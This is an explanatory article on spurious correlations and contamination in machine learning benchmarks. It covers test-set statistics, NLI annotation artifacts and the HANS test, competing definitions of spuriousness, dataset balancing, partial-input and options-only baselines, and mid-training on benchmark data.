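# Spurious correlations and contamination in benchmarks that resemble their training data

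## Test sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare machine learning models. Each item pairs a question or task with a reference answer or with tests that check the model's output. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, and readers take the score as evidence of an ability. If a model solves 90% of a set of school mathematics problems, for example, they conclude that it can do school mathematics. Spurious correlations and contamination are two reasons this conclusion may not follow. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the answer that holds in the dataset but is not part of the task, and a model can score well by relying on it. Contamination occurs when a model gets information about the test answers other than by using the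 ability the benchmark should measure. In the simplest case, the training data included the test items.

Researchers usually built a benchmark by collecting one dataset and splitting it at random. They trained the model on only one part, the training set, and scored it on the other, the test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The practice spread in the late 1980s. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, the speech collection TIMIT, whose first prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had training and test sets.

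MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, illustrates the effect of the random split. NIST, the US standards institute, had collected its training digits from two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high-school students, so models were tested on a different population of writers from the one they were trained on. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources and split the result into new training and test sets. A high MNIST score therefore shows that a model can read more digits from the same mix of writers, but it is weaker evidence that the model can read other people's handwriting.

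### What a held-out score guarantees

In return, the test score comes with a mathematical guarantee. Items are independent and identically distributed when each is a separate draw from the same process. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far the average of such draws can stray from its expected value. The application to test sets takes a few lines, as in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). Fix a model and give it 1 for each correct item and 0 for each wrong one. Its true accuracy is the probability that it gets a new item from the process right, and its measured accuracy is the average over the n items of the test set. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Call that probability δ and solve for ε:

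|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40) / 2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. A model that scores 80% on such a test has, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy between 75.7% and 84.3%. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) notes that any two of confidence, sample size and precision determine the third. At the same confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 18,400 items.

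The bound requires only that the test items are independent draws from one process and that the model does not depend on those particular items. It holds regardless of how the model works or what other data it learned from. The training data need not come from the same process, but drawing it from there makes it likely that what the model learned will also work on the test set.

Ordinary research practice does not strictly meet the second condition. Developers look at test scores, change their models and test again, which makes the model partly a function of the test items. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) shows that if developers choose T models without looking at the results, the bound on the probability of a large error grows only to 2T·exp(−2nε²). For 100 models and 1,000 items, this widens the margin from 4.3 to about 6.4 points. If each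 model depends on earlier results, the bound no longer applies. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, cite a simple strategy that can bias the score by as much as √(k/n) after k models. But they also report that other researchers who built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 found little or no overfitting of this kind after years of reuse. Accuracies fell on the new sets, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Mania and colleagues attribute this to competing models making very similar predictions, so that a thousand submissions amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

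### Two ways for the inference to fail

In a test of 1,000 four-option questions, a surface cue such as the length of an option might point to the right answer 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this cue is using a shortcut, a rule that relies on a spurious correlation in place of the intended ability. A random split puts the cue into the training and test sets in about the same proportion, so the model scores about 80% on the test set. Hoeffding's bound still holds, and the model will again score about 80% on another 1,000 questions from the same source. The score accurately measures how often the model answers such questions correctly, but it doesn't show that the model has the intended ability. The benchmark lacks what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

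A model that memorised all 1,000 questions and their answers during training, and could only guess at anything else, would score 100%. Its true accuracy would be 25%, but a naive use of the bound would put it above 95.7%. The bound fails because the model depends on the test items, so the score does not predict even how the model would do on more questions from the same source.

On a fresh set of questions from the same source, the memorising model's accuracy would drop to 25%, but the shortcut model would still score about 80%. To detect the shortcut, someone has to write questions in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer. A larger test set from the same source would only narrow the margin of error around the misleading 80% score.

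### Linzen's critique

A random test set can also hide a weakness that involves no shortcut, because the difficult cases are rare. Tal Linzen's 2019 article *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* gives an example from English grammar. A verb agrees with its subject, and the agreement is harder to track when nouns of the opposite number come between them. In Wikipedia text, 95% of subject-verb pairs have no such noun in between, and only 0.25% have three or more. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain two or three of the hardest kind. A model that got them all wrong would lose about a quarter of a point, far less than the 4.3-point margin. Linzen cited a comparison in which one network predicted the average word better than another but made three times as many agreement errors on sentences with four intervening nouns.

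A year later Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gave the prevailing practice a name, "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" evaluation, or PAID. It has three stages:

1. Pretraining. A network learns to predict words in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text whose size the developer is free to choose.
2. Fine-tuning. The developer trains the network further on the training set of a particular task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.
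3. Evaluation on a test set from the same distribution as that training set.

Linzen's first complaint is that evaluation was "pretraining-agnostic", meaning that public rankings ignored how much text a model was trained on. He estimated 3.3 billion words for BERT in October 2018, about 13 billion for XLNet and 28 billion for RoBERTa in mid-2019, and about 130 billion for T5 in October 2019, a fortyfold rise in a year. T5 then led SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with 88.9% against 89.8% for human annotators. It scored more than 20 points higher than BERT, though the two models differed mainly in scale. A person can expect to encounter fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. The ranking therefore compared combinations of design, corpus and computing power, and an efficient learner trained on a few dozen million words had no chance of showing up in it. One reply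 is that word counts are meaningless because children also learn by seeing and acting. Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the gap between 50 million and 130 billion words, and proposed testing this with models that learn from images as well as text.

Linzen granted that his first complaint, about the amount of training text, may not matter to an engineer who wants to plug in an existing model. His second complaint, that test sets are drawn from the same distribution as the training data, applies more broadly because it concerns what the score means. When a dataset is split at random, any correlation in the training set will hold approximately in the test set, so a system that has learned it can score well. His main example was the link between the word "not" and the label "contradiction" in datasets of sentence pairs. He added that comparing models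 with human annotators was arguably unfair, because the models had seen hundreds of thousands of examples from the same data-generating process, while the annotators had only their general command of the language.

He wanted to keep rankings and proposed another that would reward human-like generalisation. All models would be pretrained on the same corpus, with separate tables for smaller and smaller portions of it, and would be trained and tested separately in several languages. Experts would design the test items to be hard to solve by rules of thumb that ignore grammar. He called this normative evaluation because the items describe how a system ought to behave and do not target the weak points of one particular model. He also wanted scores for each task and linguistic phenomenon, but admitted that GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, already published such scores and that they had drawn much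 less attention than the headline number.

The remedy most relevant to later practice was the test-only benchmark. Linzen argued that designers may never build a dataset free of unintended regularities, so researchers should not fine-tune a model on the benchmark that will test it. The model should learn the task from another dataset, preferably from few examples. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) had already proposed a metric that gives higher scores to models that need less task-specific training.

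### From fine-tuning to prompting

Much of the field stopped fine-tuning on benchmarks, partly for Linzen's reason. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued that fine-tuning can lead a model to exploit spurious correlations, because it trains a highly expressive model on a narrow dataset. They introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it by prompting alone, putting the task into its input as text and leaving its weights unchanged. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt held only an instruction, so the model had no such dataset to exploit. In the few-shot setting, the prompt also held worked examples, typically 10 to 100.

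Brown and colleagues cautioned that prompting does not remove a spurious correlation that is widespread in the pretraining corpus. They also noted that a corpus taken from the web can contain the test sets themselves, because people post them online.

Both qualifications matter more now. Developers now follow pretraining with post-training, which is further training on instructions, worked answers or rewards. The training distribution relevant to a score is therefore web text plus post-training data, and no longer the benchmark's own training split. Many benchmarks draw on the same sources, because their makers collect exam questions, encyclopedia passages and programming problems that are already online. Calling this identically distributed evaluation stretches Linzen's term, by which he meant evaluation on random splits of one dataset. Those splits have the same distribution by construction,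 whereas a web crawl and a benchmark are only similar to some degree.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for selecting pretraining text that resembles benchmark items. The method converts benchmark training examples and 10 million web documents into vectors, ranks the documents by closeness to the examples, and trains a classifier to pick similar documents from the whole crawl. Even the top-ranked documents reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way, so typical web text is not much like a benchmark item. In experiments with more than 500 models, pretraining on the selected text gave the same benefit as using 2.1 times as much computation with a strong existing selection method, even though the researchers had removed text that overlapped with the test sets. Some of that gain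 was general, since selecting for 39 other benchmarks also matched or beat the existing methods on the original ten.

Developers of some recent models have recreated Linzen's original setting by including the training sets of benchmarks in mid-training. This stage, often inserted between pretraining and post-training, trains the model on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, among the mid-training data of the openly documented model OLMo 2. The mixture in *Closing the Loop* (2026) contains the training sets of GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reading benchmark DROP, and the paper also uses all three benchmarks as tests. Its developers removed every document that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test item. This guards against word-for-word copies of the test but does not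 remove correlations that the training and test sets share.

Mid-training data can change benchmark scores substantially. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the best mid-training mixture, which added mathematics and instruction data to web text, raised the score on 200 GSM8K questions by 19.5 points, while continued training on the ordinary pretraining mixture lowered it by 1.5. With 200 questions, the Hoeffding margin on each score is 9.6 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

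Researchers disagree about whether to count this as contamination. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts a model as contaminated if it has seen data from the evaluation distribution, even if it never saw a test item, because that exposure undermines claims about learning from a few examples. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish preparing for a type of task from contamination. They regard such preparation as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models. Among 56 models without fine-tuning, those from after November 2023 beat older ones with equal pretraining computation by 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000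 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and the gap shrank to half a point on both.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU did not come mainly from memorised items. The newer models had no significant lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, under the standard procedure, which scores each possible answer by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in MMLU's format, where the model chooses from a list of options, the newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU.

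## What makes a correlation spurious

Linzen's example of the word "not" comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they relate. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradicts it if the hypothesis must be false, and is neutral if the hypothesis could be either. Paid crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for the large datasets SNLI and MNLI. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.

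*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that workers relied on a few quick strategies. One was to contradict a sentence by negating something about it. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". So negation words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of the label "contradiction".

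A model trained on this data can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". That rule fails on the premise "The man is awake" and the hypothesis "The man is not sleeping", where the right answer is entailment. A random split won't expose the problem, because such pairs are as rare in the test set as in the training set. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the correlation is absent from text that people write under more natural conditions, so the rule would not help there.

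### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set, HANS, to find out whether models were using rules of this kind. They suspected three, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

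In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs supported the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it, so a model that learned the rule would usually be right when it applied. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

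For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. In one misleading pair, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". They then tested four models trained on MNLI, counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", so that chance was 50%. BERT, a leading model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS its accuracy was:

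| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

None of the other three models scored above 11% on any group of misleading pairs. The sentences were not simply too hard, since three linguists averaged 97% and crowdworkers averaged 76%, with nearly equal accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

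Joshi, Pan and He (2022) objected in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that HANS may exaggerate the problem, because its misleading pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice. They collected non-entailed pairs from MNLI itself in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise. BERT got 82.5% of these right, compared with 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, got 93.6% and 56.2% right, respectively.

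So the low HANS scores reflect more than reliance on word overlap. Still, BERT answered "entailment" almost every time instead of guessing, which the overlap rules predict and unfamiliar grammar doesn't explain. The high scores on MNLI pairs are also ambiguous, because many of those pairs may contain a negation that gives the answer away.

### Competing definitions

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one between variables that aren't causally related. It arises by coincidence or because a third factor affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers in the field and found very few that relied on this causal definition. They illustrate other definitions with a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on a metal marker whose position varied between hospitals. This correlation could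 be called spurious because the marker is irrelevant to the task, because the rule may fail on scans from other hospitals, because no doctor would diagnose this way, or because a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

These objections do not always match the statistical definition. Night brightness and tide height are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang point out that a model could still predict tides fairly well from moonlight.

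A formal definition does not necessarily settle which correlations are spurious. The definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, assumes that each training example already has a "spurious attribute", so someone must first decide which attributes qualify.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. A feature here is usually the presence of one word. If there are three labels, for example, each should have probability 1/3 given any single word. Only the way words combine should give information about the answer.

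Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in a film review. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader would not rely on it alone, because the reviewer might have written "It is amazing that anyone paid for this film". The researchers accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but they call it spurious because they want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

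Causal accounts ask what would happen if someone changed the feature. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a model f that makes a prediction from a text X, and a property Z that should not affect the prediction. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had the value z, with everything else unchanged. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

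f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change a model's estimate of whether the review is positive. This requirement applies to the model's prediction, and Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which properties should not matter. The same idea can be applied to the right answer instead. A correlation is then spurious if the feature predicts the label in the data but changing the feature would not change the right answer.

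Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar of restaurant reviews to show where the two criteria disagree. Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the opinion unchanged, so the correlation is spurious by both criteria. "Delicious" also predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the opinion. That correlation would be spurious under Gardner and colleagues' criterion but not under the causal definition.

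A feature can also matter without predicting anything on its own. Suppose that positive reviews are split equally between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". No single word predicts the label, yet removing a negation reverses the correct label. Eisenstein notes that this requires an exact balance, which would be extremely rare in real language. In practice almost every word will be correlated with the label, so he argues that researchers need knowledge of the task to identify which correlations threaten a model's reliability.

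| Feature | Spurious for Gardner and colleagues? | Spurious on the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pizza", when most pizza reviews are positive | Yes | Yes |
| "Amazing" in a film review | Yes | No, because replacing it can reverse the opinion |
| "Not" in a hypothesis | Yes | No, because removing it can change the answer |
| "Wasn't", when negation is exactly balanced | No, because it predicts nothing alone | No |

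The result for "not" is a difficulty for the causal definition, because "not" is the standard example of a spurious correlation. "Cat" raises the same difficulty. Gururangan and colleagues found that it is correlated with the contradiction label in SNLI, probably because many of the premises describe pictures of dogs. But if the premise is about a dog, changing "cat" to "dog" in the hypothesis can turn a contradiction into an entailment, so the correct label depends on the word.

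Joshi and colleagues handle such cases by distinguishing two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the label of an example that has it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

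They define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that, taken strictly, this definition makes almost every feature in language spurious, because context can alter the effect of any word. The distinction still helps explain what is wrong with the "not" rule. Understanding negation is part of the task, but the high proportion of contradictions among hypotheses with "not" comes from how crowdworkers wrote them. A model that predicts the label from that proportion does so without using the premise.

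### Testing a word for correlation

To find correlated words, Gardner and colleagues compare the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label with the share expected if the word had no connection to the label. Let n be the number of occurrences, p̂ the observed share and p₀ the expected share. The z-statistic is the difference between the shares, measured in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ).

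Suppose a word appears in 200 hypotheses, of which 130 are contradictions. The observed share is 0.65, and with three equally common labels the expected share is 1/3. The difference is 0.317 and the standard error is √(0.222 / 200), or 0.033, so z is about 9.5. Because Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, they set a strict threshold equivalent to a z of about 5, which this word would easily exceed.

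A z of 9.5 means chance alone would almost never produce such a skew if the 200 occurrences were independent. They may not be independent, because one worker with a favourite phrase can contribute many of them.

The z statistic also does not measure how strong a correlation is, because it grows with the number of occurrences. A word that appears 20,000 times and carries the label "contradiction" in 35% of cases has a z of 5, although a model that relied on it would barely beat guessing. This is why ordinary words reach high values in SNLI, where "for" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label. Nor does z show why the correlation exists or whether the word bears on the right answer, so "pizza" and "delicious" could have the same z.

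Gardner and colleagues used a simple model to show why collecting more data in the same way does not remove a spurious correlation. In the model, a task has two labels, and a word would appear equally often with each. Suppose the people writing the examples discard a negative example containing the word with probability r and keep every positive one. This leaves 1 − r negative examples for each positive one, so the positive share is 1 / (2 − r). If they discard half of the negative examples, two thirds of the remaining examples containing the word are positive. A larger dataset from the same people has the same skew and a larger z-statistic.

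### Balancing a dataset

One remedy is to add or remove examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues warned that careless removal can create a new correlation. If a researcher deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed pairs, so it now predicts that a pair is not a contradiction.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that even careful balancing cannot remove every spurious correlation without also removing what a model needs to learn. In their example, a training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' criterion. But a model can still memorise the four phrases and then misjudge "not very good" because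 it has learned that "very good" is positive.

Balancing pairs of words as well would block this, but "not good" would then appear equally often with both labels, so the model could not learn its meaning from the data. If researchers balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, no combination would predict the label, and the model would have nothing left to learn.

They also argued that some of these correlations are worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. A reader with no other information should assume the usual case, even though a story can contain exceptions. Balancing the dataset to remove these correlations would remove common sense from the training data.

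The argument about complete balancing is sound, but it leaves open how much partial balancing can achieve. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and improves generalisation. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to fall back on. Gardner and colleagues' criterion is easier to defend for a test set than for a training set, because a test of understanding does not have to teach common sense.

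McCoy and colleagues' retraining experiment is evidence for partial balancing. They added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category. To check whether BERT had only learned the templates, they tested it on another research group's sentences comparing two things, again using pairs on which the overlap rule was wrong. Accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

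Joshi and colleagues found a reason to expect such limits when they trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high word overlap, balancing the labels so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones. Recognising that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" requires knowledge of the world, and the high-overlap pairs gave the model little practice in using it. When they repeated the experiment with two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, an irrelevant feature, accuracy hardly differed between pairs with and without the marks. Balancing therefore works best on features that a model should ignore. For features like "not", the model also needs enough examples of the unusual combinations.

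How people edit the data also affects its correlations. Gardner and colleagues studied contrast sets, which are small hand-made changes to existing items. They calculated that, under strong assumptions, such edits remove single-word correlations if they change the label about half the time. In a dataset of yes/no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and nearly all the significant correlations disappeared. In a dataset of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many correlated words as the originals. This is expected if editors make a positive review negative by replacing "amazing" with "awful", because "awful" then predicts a negative label.

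### Correlations in data and shortcuts in models

A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, and a shortcut is a rule that a particular model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls the correlation a "shortcut opportunity", since a model may or may not take it. A high z-statistic shows only that the opportunity exists. The success of a classifier that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone also shows only this, because a model that sees both sentences might still compare them. Evidence of a shortcut must come from the trained model's behaviour, as in HANS.

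Gardner and colleagues ran a more direct check on an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. They gave it single words and recorded the probability it assigned to each label. For the 50 words most strongly correlated with contradiction, that label's probability was on average 12.5 percentage points higher than for the 50 words least correlated with it. The gap was 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. The model had learned the correlations, but Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

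Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve both the training set and a test set from the same source: judging by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network, in which every unit was connected to every pixel, learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

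## Answering with part of the question hidden

A partial-input test measures how much of a benchmark a model can solve without information that the task should require. The tester hides part of every item, such as the premise in natural language inference or the question in a multiple-choice exam, and asks the model for the answer. If the hidden part were necessary, the model could only guess.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the test into four steps:

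1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from every item in the training and test sets.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

The tester then compares the model's accuracy with chance and with the score for always giving the most common label. The second comparison matters when a dataset is unbalanced. On the ADD-1 dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 85.3%, but 85.3% of the test items had the same label, so the model did no better than always giving that label.

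Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in SNLI's hypotheses, and it labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a neural network on ten datasets, including ADD-1, and it beat that baseline on six. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On SPR, whose hypotheses come from templates, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%), so crowdworkers' habits are not the only source of such cues. Language models also leave cues in the hypotheses they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*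 (2024) reports that classifiers could often label these hypotheses without the premise.

### Answer options without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the test on language models by prompting alone. They showed four models only the answer options for each item, after 5 to 25 worked examples in the same form. The items came from MMLU, the school science benchmark ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short passage. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than always choosing the most common answer would give. The largest gain was 33 points, when LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the answer.

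The researchers tested three explanations, starting with memorisation. They showed models each question and asked for the letter of the correct option, but made the options useless. They filled all four with the correct answer, left them blank or removed them. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well, and accuracy was higher than always choosing the most common answer only once, by a small margin. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, but a model could still have remembered the wording of an answer without its letter.

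Next they looked for clues in single options by showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. If the model accepted k options including the right one, it scored 1/k, the chance of picking the right one among them. It scored 1/4 if it accepted none, and 0 if it accepted only wrong ones. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the accuracy when the models saw all four options together, so the models were also comparing options, as someone might pick the only even number in a list. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with single options.

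The third explanation was that models infer the missing question. When a model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it, its accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to its options-only accuracy. Balepur and colleagues examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of them, the question had the same meaning as the original, though never the same wording. A model that infers the question and then answers it still needs the science knowledge that ARC is supposed to test.

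Newer models use a similar mixture of methods. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options and read samples of their written reasoning. In one item the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model wrongly chose the bottle. Other answers relied on recalled facts or on a guess at the question. On ARC items where a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time when it answered correctly and 9% when it answered incorrectly. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

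*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found that the strongest models it compared could reconstruct about a quarter of medical exam questions from the answer options alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8%. The models could have memorized the questions or inferred them from the options. Across twelve models, accuracy averaged 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct, but most correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct.

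Prompting shows what a model does with the knowledge it already has. To find out how far the options differ statistically, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went back to training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on options alone and tested it on items it had not seen:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
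|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

These accuracies include lucky guesses. If a model can pick out the right answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)c, so s = (a − c) / (1 − c). By this formula, s is 19% for MMLU and 34% for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro was designed as a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the problem worse. Without fine-tuning, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options, so it had to learn much of the cue from the benchmark's own items.

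### Errors in both directions

A model that fails a partial-input test has only failed to find a pattern in the part it saw. Feng and colleagues showed how much such a test can miss with a toy dataset in which each item was a pair of code words. The premise A was labeled entailment when paired with the hypothesis B, contradiction with F, and neutral with D. Every code word occurred with all three labels, so neither half of an item helped predict its label, yet a model that saw both halves could get every item right by looking up the pair.

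They found a milder case in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. For example, given the premise noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered "contradiction". A person couldn't conclude that from one noun, but several similar training pairs had a child smiling at a camera in the premise and crying in the hypothesis.

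A model may use the premise even when another model can find the answer without it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI pairs that simple models had labelled correctly, most of which could be guessed from the hypothesis. They rewrote each premise to change the right answer and left the hypothesis unchanged, so a model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old label. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a green field but follows from one about the Sahara. A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences labelled 76% to 90% of the edited pairs correctly for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment.

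Full models, which see both the premise and the hypothesis, may still rely on the cues. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The gap suggests that the model relies partly on the hypothesis alone, although the items the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons. But 72.7% is far above chance, so the model must have learned more than the cues.

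In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a small model to turn English requests into database queries. A request might ask for a "url" when the database calls that column "website", so a model should need the schema, the description of the database's columns. The copy trained and tested without the schema still got 93.5% of table and column names right. The copy trained with it got 99.1% right, but only 40.4% when the researchers hid the schema. Both copies could have learned to guess the names from the request alone, but the second apparently did not depend on doing so. The unfamiliar prompt may account for some of its drop.

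### Adversarial filtering

Benchmark designers also use partial-input tests to clean their data. In adversarial filtering, they run one or more models on the candidate items, then delete the items those models can guess or replace the wrong options. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, used simple classifiers to select its wrong answers this way. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues concluded that such a filter may produce items just hard enough to fool the filtering models. GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, has a similar weakness. Its items are harder to guess than HellaSwag's when a model is prompted with the options alone, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

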